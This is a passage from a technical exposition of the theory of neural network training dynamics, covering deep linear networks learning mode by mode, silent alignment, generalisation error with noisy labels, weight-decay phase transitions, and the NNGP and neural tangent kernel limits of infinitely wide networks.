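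This matters more when examples recur more often. Goldt and colleagues repeated their experiments with finite training sets and saw the same qualitative behaviour when the sets were large. With small sets, the conclusion about size reversed, and students with more units than the teacher reached the lowest final error, even when only the first layer was trained.

The overlap equations require Gaussian pre-activations, which is a weaker assumption than Gaussian inputs. A weighted sum of many independent inputs is nearly Gaussian whatever their distribution, unless a few weights dominate. Correlated Gaussian inputs only require more overlaps, as in the work of Yoshida and Okada. Images are harder to handle because their pixels depend on one another in ways that a covariance matrix does not capture.

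The restriction to few hidden units is the hardest to relax. The student has N(N + 1)/2 distinct overlaps with itself and NM with the teacher. Ten units in each network give 155 equations, and the number grows as the square of the width. Goldt and colleagues used symmetry to reduce these to eight equations for any N ≥ M, assuming that all units in the same role behave alike. This assumption ignores the small random differences between overlaps. Each difference is only of order 1/√d, but when N is proportional to d there are about d² of them, and their combined effect on the error is no longer negligible. Zhou and colleagues therefore track their distribution.

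## Learning one mode at a time in deep linear networks

Linear networks can be analysed without tracking the rapidly growing number of overlaps. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that under certain conditions gradient flow splits into separate one-variable equations, one for each direction in which the teacher acts on its input. These equations don't depend on the network's width and have exact solutions at any depth.

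### One equation per mode

A linear network with L hidden layers has D = L + 1 weight matrices and computes Wx, where W = W_D ⋯ W₁. Let the teacher be a matrix B with C outputs. Its singular value decomposition is

B = Σₖ sₖ pₖqₖᵀ,

where the vectors pₖ are orthonormal, and so are the vectors qₖ. Each term of the sum is a mode. It takes the component of the input along qₖ and produces an output along pₖ, multiplied by the singular value sₖ.

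Suppose that the inputs are whitened, meaning that their covariance matrix is the identity. The squared loss is then half the sum of the squared entries of W − B, plus a constant. For two weight matrices, gradient flow reads

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(B − W₂W₁) and dW₂/dt = (B − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ.

Now let the weights start out aligned with the teacher:

W₁ = Σₖ bₖ rₖqₖᵀ and W₂ = Σₖ cₖ pₖrₖᵀ,

with orthonormal vectors rₖ in the hidden layer. Products of different modes vanish, because the rₖ are orthogonal, and what remains is

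dbₖ/dt = cₖ(sₖ − bₖcₖ) and dcₖ/dt = bₖ(sₖ − bₖcₖ).

This is the two-weight network abx again, with one copy for each mode. With D matrices that all contribute the same factor b, the student's strength in a mode is a = b^D, and each factor obeys db/dt = b^(D−1)(s − a). The chain rule gives

da/dt = D a^(2−2/D) (s − a).

For D = 2 the solution is an S-shaped curve,

a(t) = s / [1 + (s/a₀ − 1) exp(−2st)],

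which reaches half of its final height at t = (1/2s) log(s/a₀ − 1). The table gives this time for a strong and a weak mode that both start from a₀ = 0.001.

| Weight matrices D | Half strength, s = 4 | Half strength, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 3.45 |
| 3 | 2.37 | 9.14 |

A single matrix learns the teacher's strong and weak modes at the same rate, but with two matrices, the weak mode is still below 1% of its final strength when the strong one is half learned. This happens because the layers are multiplied together, so the gradient for each matrix contains all the others. A mode therefore grows in proportion to both its current size and its strength in the teacher.

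Between two such rises the loss is nearly flat, because the network is close to a saddle point, a stationary point from which the loss can still fall in some direction. Theorists call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Every local minimum of the loss is global, so the network does not get stuck permanently. If the hidden layer has N units and the teacher has more than N modes, the student ends with the N strongest modes.

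The wait before a mode is learned depends much more strongly on the initial weights in deeper networks. With two matrices, halving every weight delays a mode by only 0.69/s. With D > 2 matrices, the wait is about b₀^(−(D−2))/((D − 2)s), where b₀ is the initial factor in each layer. Halving the weights in a network with four matrices therefore quadruples the wait.

Saxe and colleagues also trained linear networks with 2 to 99 weight matrices on MNIST, using an initial end-to-end strength of 0.001 and a learning rate tuned for each depth. The number of training steps levelled off as depth grew. With initial matrices drawn from a Gaussian distribution instead, the number of steps kept growing with depth, even when the matrices were scaled to preserve the length of a typical vector. A product of many Gaussian matrices stretches a few directions and shrinks nearly all the others, so most modes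 start with almost no strength. Random orthogonal matrices avoid this, and the training time did not depend on depth when they were used.

### Unequal layers

The solution assumed that every layer contributes the same factor. For two layers, the equations for b and c imply that δ = b² − c² never changes. Since (b² + c²)² = δ² + 4a², the strength of the mode obeys

da/dt = √(δ² + 4a²) (s − a).

With δ = 0 this is the equation for balanced layers. If δ is much larger than s, the square root is nearly constant, and every mode approaches its final value at the rate δ. Starting from a = 0 with δ = 20, the modes with s = 4 and s = 1 both reach half their final values at about t = 0.035. One layer then has large weights that change little relative to their size, and the learning happens in the other layer, as in lazy training. Increasing the imbalance between layers therefore moves a network from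 rich to lazy behaviour at fixed width. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) treats networks in which every hidden direction has the same imbalance.

For whole matrices, the conserved quantity is W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂, and a deeper network has one such quantity for each pair of neighbouring layers. Small random weights start with a small imbalance, which stays small while the weights grow, so balance is a reasonable approximation. If the random weights are large and P, N and d grow in proportion, the modes stay coupled and the theory needs correlation and response functions.

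### How random weights become aligned

Alignment looks like the least realistic premise, since it requires the initial weights to contain the teacher's singular vectors. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, showed that training from small random weights produces it. Take a teacher with one output, s q·x, and a student with first-layer matrix W₁ and output weights c. While the output is negligible,

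dc/dt = s W₁q and dW₁/dt = s c qᵀ.

The sum c + W₁q grows as exp(st), the difference c − W₁q shrinks as exp(−st), and the part of W₁ that acts on inputs orthogonal to q does not change. After a few multiples of 1/s, the growing part dominates and both layers are aligned. The loss falls noticeably only when the product of the layers approaches s, which takes a time of order (1/s) log(s/ε²) for initial weights of size ε. Smaller initial weights delay the fall in the loss but not the alignment, so the layers align while the loss is still flat, which Atanasov and colleagues call silent alignment.

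It has a consequence for the neural tangent kernel, the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at two inputs. After alignment, the kernel is proportional to

x·x′ + (D − 1)(q·x)(q·x′)

and changes only in overall scale. The trained network then computes the same function as kernel regression with its final kernel. A network can therefore learn features and still end up as a kernel method, although the kernel depends on the labels. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones, the kernel finished aligning at about t = 50, and the loss began to fall at about t = 300.

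With several outputs, alignment and growth are harder to separate in time, because the weakest mode must align before the strongest one grows. This requires 1/s_min to be much smaller than (1/s_max) log(s_max/ε²). In the earlier example, with s = 4 and s = 1 and an initial strength ε² of 0.001, these times are 1 and 2.1, so they are barely separated.

Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, extended the result to the case where d, N and C grow together and the number of teacher modes is proportional to d. The student's output weights start at zero, and its hidden units start with random orthogonal weight vectors of equal, small length, so all hidden directions share one imbalance δ. The student's singular directions align in a time of order one, while the loss stays at its initial value. By time z log(1/δ), the student has learned the singular values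 above 1/(2z). This threshold agrees with the single-mode formula, but the many separate steps merge into a continuous sweep from large to small singular values. Simulations at d = 500 approached the predicted curves as δ decreased. The theory covers the student's fit to the training data but not its error on fresh inputs.

In networks with three or more weight matrices, alignment and learning both take a time proportional to ε^(−(D−2)), so smaller initial weights no longer separate them in time. Atanasov and colleagues still saw alignment come first in a simulated network with three matrices. With four matrices, Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, found that alignment finished only around when the singular values rose. The aligned solution therefore predicts learning times less well in deeper networks.

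When the inputs are not whitened, the modes still evolve separately if the principal axes of the inputs coincide with the vectors qₖ. A mode with input variance λ then obeys da/dt = 2λa(s − a). Saxe and colleagues found that MNIST nearly meets this condition. For a general covariance matrix Σ, the first layer initially aligns with Σq and must turn towards q while the loss is already falling. Atanasov and colleagues whitened 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs to different degrees and trained a ReLU network on them. The closer the inputs were to white, the better the final kernel reproduced the network's predictions.

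### Accuracy can fall while the loss is flat

Like alignment, accuracy can change without a visible change in the loss. A classifier assigns an input to the class with the largest output, so it can be accurate even when all its outputs are tiny. Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) report in *The Accuracy Well* that the accuracy of networks with small initial weights often rises early, falls to a low point at about the time the loss starts to drop, and recovers much later.

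The mode equations show how accuracy can fall during training and then recover. For a student that starts at a = 0 with a small imbalance δ, early growth follows a = (δ/2) sinh(2st). At first a is proportional to s, so the student is approximately a scaled-down copy of the teacher, and its largest output is for the correct class. For modes with s = 4 and s = 1, the ratio of strengths starts at 4 but reaches 411 at t = 1. The student then consists almost entirely of the stronger mode, which may not distinguish all the classes. Accuracy recovers when the other modes grow.

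A single weight matrix moves in a straight line from its starting point to the least-squares solution. Gusev and colleagues proved that its training accuracy cannot fall by more than the fraction of examples that the least-squares solution misclassifies. On MNIST, linear networks with two and three matrices showed a pronounced drop in accuracy, but a single matrix did not. For one synthetic task, they proved that accuracy rises to 100%, falls to zero and returns to 100%. The drop also appeared in ReLU and convolutional networks, so it does not depend on linearity, although the proofs assume linear networks.

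### Noise from stochastic gradients

Gradient flow leaves out the randomness of training on small batches. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) added this randomness to the mode equations in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, using fresh batches and still assuming aligned and balanced weights. Each mode still has its own equation, now with a noise term that depends on the mode's strength.

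For one noiseless example x, the gradient update of an aligned mode equals the average update multiplied by (q·x)². The random part of this update is therefore proportional to the average growth rate, which for two matrices peaks at a = s/2 and vanishes at a = s. Corlouer and colleagues likewise find that the noise along a mode peaks before the student has fully learned that mode, then dies away. With noisy labels, however, the mode's strength keeps fluctuating around its final value.

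In simulations of a student network with six weight matrices, stochastic gradients made the student learn the modes later but in the same order. The qualitative predictions also held without the alignment and balance assumptions.

### Too few examples and noisy labels

The student has so far learned the matrix that best fits its training data. With few examples or noisy labels, this matrix differs from the teacher. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, calculated the resulting error for a single weight vector under full-batch gradient flow, in work that Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020) later published in its final form. If the teacher's weights have variance one and the student starts from zero, the generalisation error is

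e(t) = ½ ⟨ exp(−2λt) + (σ²/λ)(1 − exp(−λt))² ⟩,

where the average runs over the eigenvalues λ of the matrix formed by summing xxᵀ/d over the training inputs. The first term is the part of the teacher that the student has yet to learn, and the second is label noise that it has fitted.

For large d, the nonzero eigenvalues lie between (√(P/d) − 1)² and (√(P/d) + 1)². If P is smaller than d, a fraction 1 − P/d of the eigenvalues is also exactly zero. These belong to the directions that gradient flow leaves unchanged. Very small nonzero eigenvalues do the most damage, because the fitted noise is proportional to 1/λ. They occur when P is close to d. Training to the end gives

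e = ½ [1 − P/d + σ²(P/d)/(1 − P/d)] for P < d

e = ½ σ²/(P/d − 1) for P > d.

The table evaluates these formulas for σ² = 0.2 and compares them with the best weight decay, which is Bayes-optimal for a Gaussian teacher.

| P/d | Trained to the end | Best weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 1 | diverges | 0.18 |
| 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

More data can therefore make a fully trained student worse, but a well-regularised student always improves. Stopping early works almost as well as weight decay, because the student learns the harmful directions, those with small eigenvalues, last. The ideal stopping time for a direction with eigenvalue λ is (1/λ) log(1 + λ/σ²), so no single time is ideal for every direction. Even so, at this noise level early stopping kept the error on noisy labels within 3% of the best possible.

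Advani and Saxe then studied deep linear networks with one output, without assuming whitened inputs. When the initial weights are small, the training of all D matrices reduces to d + 1 variables, one for each input direction and one that scales the speed at which all the others change. Depth slows the start of training, but directions with λ = 0 remain frozen and those with small eigenvalues are still learned last. Simulations at several depths agreed with the reduced equations.

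In a nonlinear network with a fixed random first layer, the width N replaces d, and the error peaks at P = N. Widening the network beyond that point moves the small eigenvalues away from zero and lowers the peak, which is one reason very large networks need not overfit badly.

### Which teacher modes the data reveal

Lampinen and Ganguli studied teachers with many outputs and only a few modes. They trained the student on d orthonormal inputs with noise, so it learns the teacher matrix B plus a random matrix whose entries have variance 1/d. The question is which of the teacher's modes can still be detected in this sum.

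The random matrix has singular values between 1 − √(C/d) and 1 + √(C/d). In the limit of large d, with C no greater than d, a teacher mode stands out from these only if s > (C/d)^(1/4). Below that threshold, the leading singular vectors of the data have no overlap with the teacher's. Above it, the mode appears in the data with the inflated strength

ŝ = √((1 + s²)(C/d + s²)) / s,

and the data's singular vectors have an overlap O with the teacher's. A student with these vectors and strength a has squared error a² + s² − 2asO in that mode. The best strength is a = sO, which leaves a fraction 1 − O² of the teacher's mode unexplained. For half as many outputs as inputs, the threshold is 0.84 and the noise ends at 1.71.

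| Teacher s | Strength ŝ in the data | Overlap O | Lowest unexplained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.71, the edge of the noise | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 2.37 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 0.92 | 0.16 |

A mode just above the threshold is thus detectable but of little use. The student learns the data's modes in order of singular value, largest first. With two weight matrices and a starting value of a₀ = 0.001, the mode with s = 2 reaches half strength at t = 1.6 and the strongest noise mode does so at t = 2.2. The test error falls until about t = 2.2 and then rises. Its lowest value during training depends on the teacher's singular values and hardly at all on the student's width, provided the student has enough hidden units.

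With a single teacher mode, stopping training at the right moment achieves the lowest error in the table. With several modes, the strong ones have already overshot to ŝ by the time the network learns the weak ones. Lampinen and Ganguli therefore proposed to compute the singular values of the data directly, set each one to sO and discard the rest. This method is never worse than gradient descent in this setting. In their simulations with 100 inputs and 50 outputs, students with small random weights reached the same lowest error as aligned ones but took longer. Leaky ReLU networks went through similar stages but began to overfit earlier.

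The same theory explains how one task can help with another. Two teachers with s = 0.8 are each below the threshold. If they respond to the same input direction and the student learns both together, their combined strength is 0.8√2 ≈ 1.13. Doubling the number of outputs raises the threshold only to 1, so the shared direction becomes detectable. The benefit depends on how well the tasks' input directions align, and the output directions make no difference. If the alignment is poor, joint training can worsen performance on a task with a moderate signal.

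### When learned features lower the error

In these results, the student gained from the order in which it learned the modes. In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) asked whether the hidden features themselves become more useful. They took one gradient step in an infinitely wide linear network with mean-field parameterisation, then fitted a new output by ridge regression (least squares with weight decay) on the features of hidden layer ℓ.

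Let K be the matrix of scaled inner products between training inputs and y the vector of labels. Before the step, the features of every layer have inner products K. After it, they have

K + (η²/P²) [ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6] K y yᵀ K.

The factor in square brackets is 1, 5 and 14 for the first three layers, so the step changes deeper layers more. The step multiplies every prediction of the fitted function by the same constant, which is at least one. This undoes part of the shrinkage from weight decay but also amplifies the fitted noise.

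This is no help if all input directions have the same variance. Bhandarkar and Hanin proved that no step size and weight decay then beat well-tuned ridge regression on the original inputs, as one would expect from the optimality result above. A gain requires structure in the inputs. Suppose that one direction has variance 1 + ν and the others variance one, and let ρ, between −1 and 1, be the alignment of the teacher with that direction. For P < d, a suitable step is certain to beat every ridge regression on the original inputs if

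(1 + νP/d)² / [ν(1 + ν)(1 − P/d)²] < ρ²/σ² < (1 + νP/d)³ / [ν(1 + ν)(1 − P/d)³].

With P/d = 0.2 and ν = 10, this is the range from 0.13 to 0.48. The condition is sufficient, so a gain may also exist outside the range. It applies only to one step from ordinary random weights, not to longer training.

### Weight decay and the effect of depth

Without weight decay, linear networks that start from small weights and are trained to convergence on whitened inputs reach the same matrix whatever their depth, provided that no hidden layer is too narrow. Depth affects only the path that training takes to that matrix, unless weight decay is added, in which case the solution also depends on depth. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, found that lowering the weight decay makes the modes appear in the solution one after another, through phase transitions whose type depends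 on depth.

For whitened inputs, the transitions follow from a short calculation. Add β times the sum of all squared weights to the squared error. For a given a, equal factors in all layers have the smallest sum of squares, so the cost of a mode is

(s − a)² + Dβ a^(2/D).

With two matrices, the penalty is 2βa and the minimum is at a = s − β, or at zero if β exceeds s, so the mode switches on continuously as β falls below s. With D ≥ 3 matrices, the penalty rises infinitely steeply at a = 0, so zero always remains a local minimum. As β decreases, the global minimum jumps from a = 0 to a = s(D − 2)/(D − 1). For three matrices, this happens at β = (s/2)^(4/3), and a jumps to s/2. The continuous change is the second-order transition described by Ladewig and colleagues, and the jump is their first-order transition. Their calculation is for zero temperature, where width does not matter once it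 exceeds the numbers of inputs and outputs. A Gibbs posterior at nonzero temperature does depend on width.

The jump helps with noisy data. For Lampinen and Ganguli's teacher with C/d = 1/2, the smallest β that removes all the noise modes is 1.71 with two matrices and 0.81 with three.

| Teacher s | Best strength sO | Two matrices | Three matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.63 | 0.66 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 1.54 | 2.66 |

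A network with two weight matrices subtracts the same amount from every mode, so removing the noise also weakens the signal considerably. Adding a third matrix makes the network subtract less from strong modes than from weak ones, which brings it close to the best possible values.

Training may not find this solution. With three matrices, each factor b in a mode obeys db/dt = b²(ŝ − b³) − βb, so small initial weights decay to zero. At β = 0.81, the mode with s = 2 grows only if b starts above about 0.35. The argument that random weights align before they grow requires smaller initial weights than this.

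## Gaussian-process limits of infinitely wide networks

Deep linear networks with small initial weights learn in stages at any width. If the weights instead start at order one, and the width N goes to infinity with the number of examples P held fixed, a network under standard parameterisation behaves like kernel regression. The kernel depends on the architecture but not on the labels, and it differs between gradient descent and Bayesian inference.

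### The kernel of a random network

Consider a network with L hidden layers of N units each, no biases, and independent standard normal weights. Each weighted sum is multiplied by 1/√d in the first layer and by 1/√N in every later layer, including the output. Averages here are over the weights with the inputs fixed, whereas the overlap equations use averages over random inputs with the weights fixed.

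For two inputs x and x′, the pre-activations of a first-layer unit are jointly Gaussian with covariance K₀(x, x′) = x·x′/d. With one hidden layer, the output is 1/√N times a sum of N independent terms aᵢg(wᵢ·x/√d), each with mean zero. By the central limit theorem, its values at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian as N grows. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. Its mean is zero, so its covariance determines it completely. Neal derived this result in the 1990s.

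In a deeper network, the same sum gives the pre-activations of the second layer. Two units in that layer have separate weights and therefore zero covariance, which for Gaussian variables means that they are independent. The argument can then start again one layer up. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, used it to obtain the recursion

K_ℓ(x, x′) = ⟨g(u) g(v)⟩,

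where u and v are Gaussian with the variances and covariance that K_(ℓ−1) assigns to x and x′. The last kernel, K_L, is the covariance of the outputs and is called the NNGP kernel, for neural network Gaussian process.

This derivation takes the layers to infinite width one after another. If they widen together, the units feeding the second layer are never exactly Gaussian, and their deviations could in principle survive in the limit. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) proved in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* that the deviations vanish for any continuous activation function that grows no faster than linearly.

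For the activation g(z) = erf(z/√2), the average is the arcsine formula from the overlap equations. Let two inputs give pre-activations with variance one and correlation 0.5. After one layer,

K₁(x, x′) = (2/π) arcsin(0.5/2) = 0.161 and K₁(x, x) = (2/π) arcsin(1/2) = 0.333,

so the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.483. A second layer lowers it only to 0.479, because the pre-activations have become smaller and the erf curve is nearly straight for small arguments. Raising the weight variance to 3 in the later layers keeps the pre-activations at variance one. The second layer then lowers the correlation to 0.465, and with enough layers it tends to zero, so that every pair of different inputs looks unrelated.

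Deeper networks approach the limit more slowly as their width grows. Matthews and colleagues compared 2,000 random ReLU networks with 2,000 draws from the matching Gaussian process, and at equal width the distance between the two sets grew with the number of layers. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (2026) gives a theorem on the speed of convergence for a broad class of architectures. Its simulations include recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every time step.

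If the random network serves as the prior, Bayesian inference reduces to matrix algebra. Let K be the P × P matrix of NNGP kernel values on the training inputs, k(x) the vector of kernel values between x and those inputs, and y the vector of labels. With label noise of variance σ², the posterior mean is

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y.

Matthews and colleagues compared the Gaussian process with long sampling runs for Bayesian networks with three hidden layers of 50 units. The two agreed closely on five of six small data sets. On the sixth, which concerns the drag on yacht hulls and has the most input variables, the finite network predicted better. For one data set of 100 points, sampling took 44 hours on ten processor cores, whereas the Gaussian process took seconds.

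### The kernel of gradient descent

Gradient flow leads to a second kernel. Let E be half the sum of squared training errors. If each parameter θₚ moves at the rate −∂E/∂θₚ, the chain rule gives, for any input x,

df(x)/dt = −Σ_μ Θ(x, x_μ) (f(x_μ) − y_μ), with Θ(x, x′) = Σₚ (∂f(x)/∂θₚ)(∂f(x′)/∂θₚ).

The function Θ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). This equation is exact at any width, but at finite width Θ changes with the weights.

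For one hidden layer, differentiating with respect to the output weights and the hidden weights gives

Θ(x, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ g(hᵢ) g(hᵢ′) + (x·x′/d) (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ² g′(hᵢ) g′(hᵢ′),

where hᵢ and hᵢ′ are the pre-activations of unit i on the two inputs. Both sums are averages over many independent units, so at infinite width they equal their expected values. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, extended this to any depth:

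Θ_ℓ = K_ℓ + Θ_(ℓ−1) K̇_ℓ, with Θ₀ = K₀ and K̇_ℓ(x, x′) = ⟨g′(u) g′(v)⟩.

Here u and v are the same Gaussian pair as in the recursion for K_ℓ. The term K_ℓ comes from the weights just above layer ℓ, and the other term comes from all the weights below it. In the erf example, K̇₁ is 0.329 off the diagonal and 0.368 on it. The NTK is then 0.161 + 0.5 × 0.329 = 0.325 for the two different inputs and 0.701 for an input with itself, giving a correlation of 0.464.

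Jacot and colleagues also proved that the kernel Θ stays constant during training at infinite width, for smooth activation functions and any fixed training time. At large finite N, the kernel changes by order 1/N, even though each pre-activation moves by about 1/√N, as in any lazy network. The kernel changes less because the shift of unit i is proportional to its output weight aᵢ, which is as often negative as positive, so most of the shifts cancel in the average. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved a bound of order 1/√N on the kernel's change but measured changes closer to 1/N in ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 MNIST images.

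With Θ constant, the equation for the outputs is linear. Writing Θ for the P × P matrix on the training inputs and f for the vector of outputs on them, the solution is

f(t) − y = exp(−Θt) (f(0) − y).

The training error along each eigenvector of Θ decays exponentially at a rate equal to the corresponding eigenvalue. Training does not show the plateaus and S-shaped curves that occur with small initial weights, because the growth of one layer no longer speeds up the learning of another.

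### Which kernel describes which training

The NTK describes gradient flow on all the weights. The NNGP kernel describes the Gibbs posterior, and therefore also Langevin dynamics with weight decay at equilibrium. It also describes gradient flow on the output weights alone, since the tangent kernel then consists only of the term K_L. The table illustrates the difference for networks with one hidden layer of erf units, trained on a single noiseless example with label y. It gives the prediction, averaged over random networks, for a test input whose correlation with the training input is 0.5.

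| Training | Kernel | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbs posterior, temperature → 0 | NNGP | 0.483y |
| Gradient flow on the output weights | NNGP | 0.483y |
| Gradient flow on all weights | NTK | 0.464y |

Gradient flow on all the weights gives different average predictions from the Bayesian posterior because it also uses the derivatives of the hidden units, which add a term to the kernel with a different dependence on the angle between inputs. The spread around the average comes from the part of each network's initial random function that the training data do not constrain. When only the output weights are trained, the outputs have exactly the distribution of the Bayesian posterior. Lee, Xiao and colleagues showed that after training all the weights, the outputs are still Gaussian across initialisations but in general are not samples from the posterior of any probabilistic model.

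### Deep linear networks lose their depth

The exception is a network in which the two kernels are proportional. If g(z) = z, then ⟨uv⟩ reproduces the covariance it started from and g′ is one, so

K_L = x·x′/d and Θ_L = (L + 1) x·x′/d.

In an infinitely wide linear network, depth leaves the NNGP kernel unchanged and multiplies the NTK by a constant, which only makes training faster. A different weight variance would add another constant factor. The network therefore performs linear regression at any depth. For Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels, its error equals that of a single linear unit trained from random initial weights of unit variance.

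The infinite-width limit of a deep linear network has a kernel proportional to x·x′, which does not capture the effects of depth seen at finite width. Small initial weights make finite-width networks learn in stages. Weight decay makes modes appear in jumps when there are three or more weight matrices. In the Gibbs posterior, finite width and the labels rescale the kernel.

### How a kernel learns from a teacher

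To predict the generalisation error, decompose the kernel into components that do not interfere with one another on average. These are functions φₖ(x) that satisfy

⟨K(x, x′) φₖ(x′)⟩ = λₖ φₖ(x),

with the average over x′, and that are orthonormal under the input distribution. The teacher is a sum Σₖ cₖφₖ(x). Let r₀ be the ridge parameter, the number that regression adds to the diagonal of the kernel matrix (the σ² of the posterior mean). It is zero for a network trained to fit its labels exactly.

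Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, calculated the average error by adding training examples one at a time. Let G be the posterior covariance of the coefficients in a Bayesian model whose prior variances are the λₖ. With φ the vector of component values φₖ(x) on a new example, the update is

G → G − GφφᵀG / (r₀ + φᵀGφ).

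The exact average of this fraction is difficult, so they averaged the numerator and the denominator separately. The average of φᵀGφ is the trace of G, the variance that remains in the output on a fresh input. The denominator then becomes an effective ridge r, which satisfies

r = r₀ + Σₖ rλₖ/(r + Pλₖ).

The replica method gives the same result. In the form given by Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, which includes label noise, and with the factor of one half used here, the error is

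e = [ Σₖ cₖ² (r/(r + Pλₖ))² + σ²S ] / (2(1 − S)), with S = Σₖ Pλₖ²/(r + Pλₖ)².

We can check the formula against linear regression, which has d components, each with λₖ = 1/d and, on average, cₖ² = 1/d. For P < d and r₀ = 0, r = 1 − P/d and S = P/d, and the formula reproduces the error of full-batch gradient flow on a single linear unit.

On average, the student has learned a fraction Pλₖ/(r + Pλₖ) of component k. This fraction reaches one half when P = r/λₖ, so the student learns components with large eigenvalues first. If the teacher's power cₖ² falls as k^(−a) and the eigenvalues as k^(−b), the error without a ridge falls as P^(−min(a − 1, 2b)). This order also explains why some tasks are easier than others for the same kernel. Canatar and colleagues found that the NTK has nearly the same eigenvalues on MNIST zeros and ones as on eights and nines, but the labels of the zeros and ones lie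 more in the leading components, and their error falls faster.

### Why degree q needs d^q examples

Suppose the inputs are isotropic, for example uniformly distributed on a sphere. If the network's random weights are also isotropic, its kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs. The kernel's components are then polynomials grouped by degree, and all components of degree q share one eigenvalue. For large d there are about d^q/q! of them. Their eigenvalues sum to at most the average of K(x, x), which is of order one, so each is at most of order d^(−q). A component is learned when Pλₖ becomes comparable to r, which for degree q takes on the order of d^q examples.

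While the student learns one degree, the higher degrees have two effects. Their eigenvalues add to the ridge, and the teacher's power in them acts as label noise. For a teacher with a single erf unit of unit norm, the series

(2/π) arcsin(c/2) = c/π + c³/(24π) + …

gives both the power of the teacher in each degree and the total eigenvalue that the NNGP kernel of a one-layer erf network assigns to it.

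| Degree | Components at d = 100 | Share of the teacher's variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 95.5% |
| 3 | 171,600 | 4.0% |
| 5 | 92 million | 0.4% |

Even degrees are absent because erf is an odd function. Without biases, this kernel cannot learn an even function from any amount of data. For noiseless labels and no ridge, the formula gives an error of 0.167 before training, 0.039 at P = d and 0.0083 at P = 10d. The error then levels off at 0.0075 and stays there until P is of order d³. By contrast, the error of a student with one erf unit, trained by one-pass gradient descent, goes to zero once P is a large enough multiple of d.

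Bordelon and colleagues tested their formula on trained networks. Two-layer ReLU students with 10,000 units learned low-degree polynomials first, at the predicted sample sizes. The measured error also followed the theory closely when student and teacher were both random two-layer ReLU networks with 8,000 units and d = 25. A random teacher of that width is nearly a draw from a Gaussian process, so this is a favourable case for a kernel. Canatar and colleagues trained students with 50,000 units on a linear teacher and found agreement with the theory up to a certain P, beyond which the network's finite width dominated the error.

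### Why the limit excludes feature learning

The one-unit teacher illustrates a more general argument, whose first premise is that training is lazy, meaning that each hidden unit barely changes. Whether this holds depends on the parameterisation. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) notes that an infinitely wide network in mean-field parameterisation provably learns features.

Both kernels are averages over hidden units, so small changes in every unit leave them fixed. Jacot and colleagues point out that the hidden layers still learn something, since many small changes add up to a visible change in the output. The term Θ_(ℓ−1)K̇_ℓ in the NTK measures this effect, but it uses the derivatives of the initial random network. Two teachers with the same inputs and different labels therefore lead to the same kernel, and the hidden layers form no representation specific to either teacher.

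The kernel before training depends on depth, activation function and weight variance. On isotropic inputs, the kernel is the same in every direction, so learning a teacher that depends on a single direction takes as many examples as learning an arbitrary polynomial of the same degree. A network that finds the direction needs far fewer, as the single erf student shows. The infinite-width limit under standard parameterisation therefore omits the learning of directions, which can change how the required number of examples grows with the input dimension d.

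The argument is weaker for structured inputs. If the inputs vary most along the directions the teacher depends on, the corresponding eigenvalues are large from the start and a fixed kernel may do well. The argument also does not apply to all kernel methods, since the final kernel of a silently aligned network contains the teacher's direction. Fixing the kernel before the labels have influenced it is what prevents feature learning.

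### Corrections in powers of 1/N

Real networks have finite width N, so a natural approach is to start from the infinite-width solution and add corrections in powers of 1/N. Yaida, and separately Dyer and Gur-Ari, developed such expansions, and *Bayesian inference with finitely wide neural networks* (2023) takes a similar approach.

The leading correction is easiest to see in a Bayesian network with one hidden layer. With the hidden weights fixed and the output weights random, the output is exactly Gaussian, and its covariance is the empirical kernel

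K̂(x, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ g(hᵢ) g(hᵢ′).

A finite network is a mixture of Gaussian processes, one for each possible K̂. The entries of K̂ vary around the NNGP kernel with a variance of order 1/N. Training data make some values of K̂ more probable than others, so the labels begin to influence the kernel.

For linear units and noiseless labels, with K invertible, the calculation is short. To leading order, the posterior average of an entry of K̂ shifts by its covariance with the logarithm of the likelihood, −½ yᵀK̂⁻¹y − ½ log det K̂. For Gaussian pre-activations, the covariance of two entries of K̂ is a sum of products of entries of K, divided by N, and the result is

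⟨K̂⟩ = K + (yyᵀ − K)/N.

The term yyᵀ/N increases the similarity between inputs with the same label, which is a first sign of feature learning. A similar effect appears in gradient descent. Jacot and colleagues observed that the NTK of ReLU networks grew during training, clearly at width 500 but hardly at all at width 10,000. They attributed the faster convergence of their narrower networks on MNIST to this growth.

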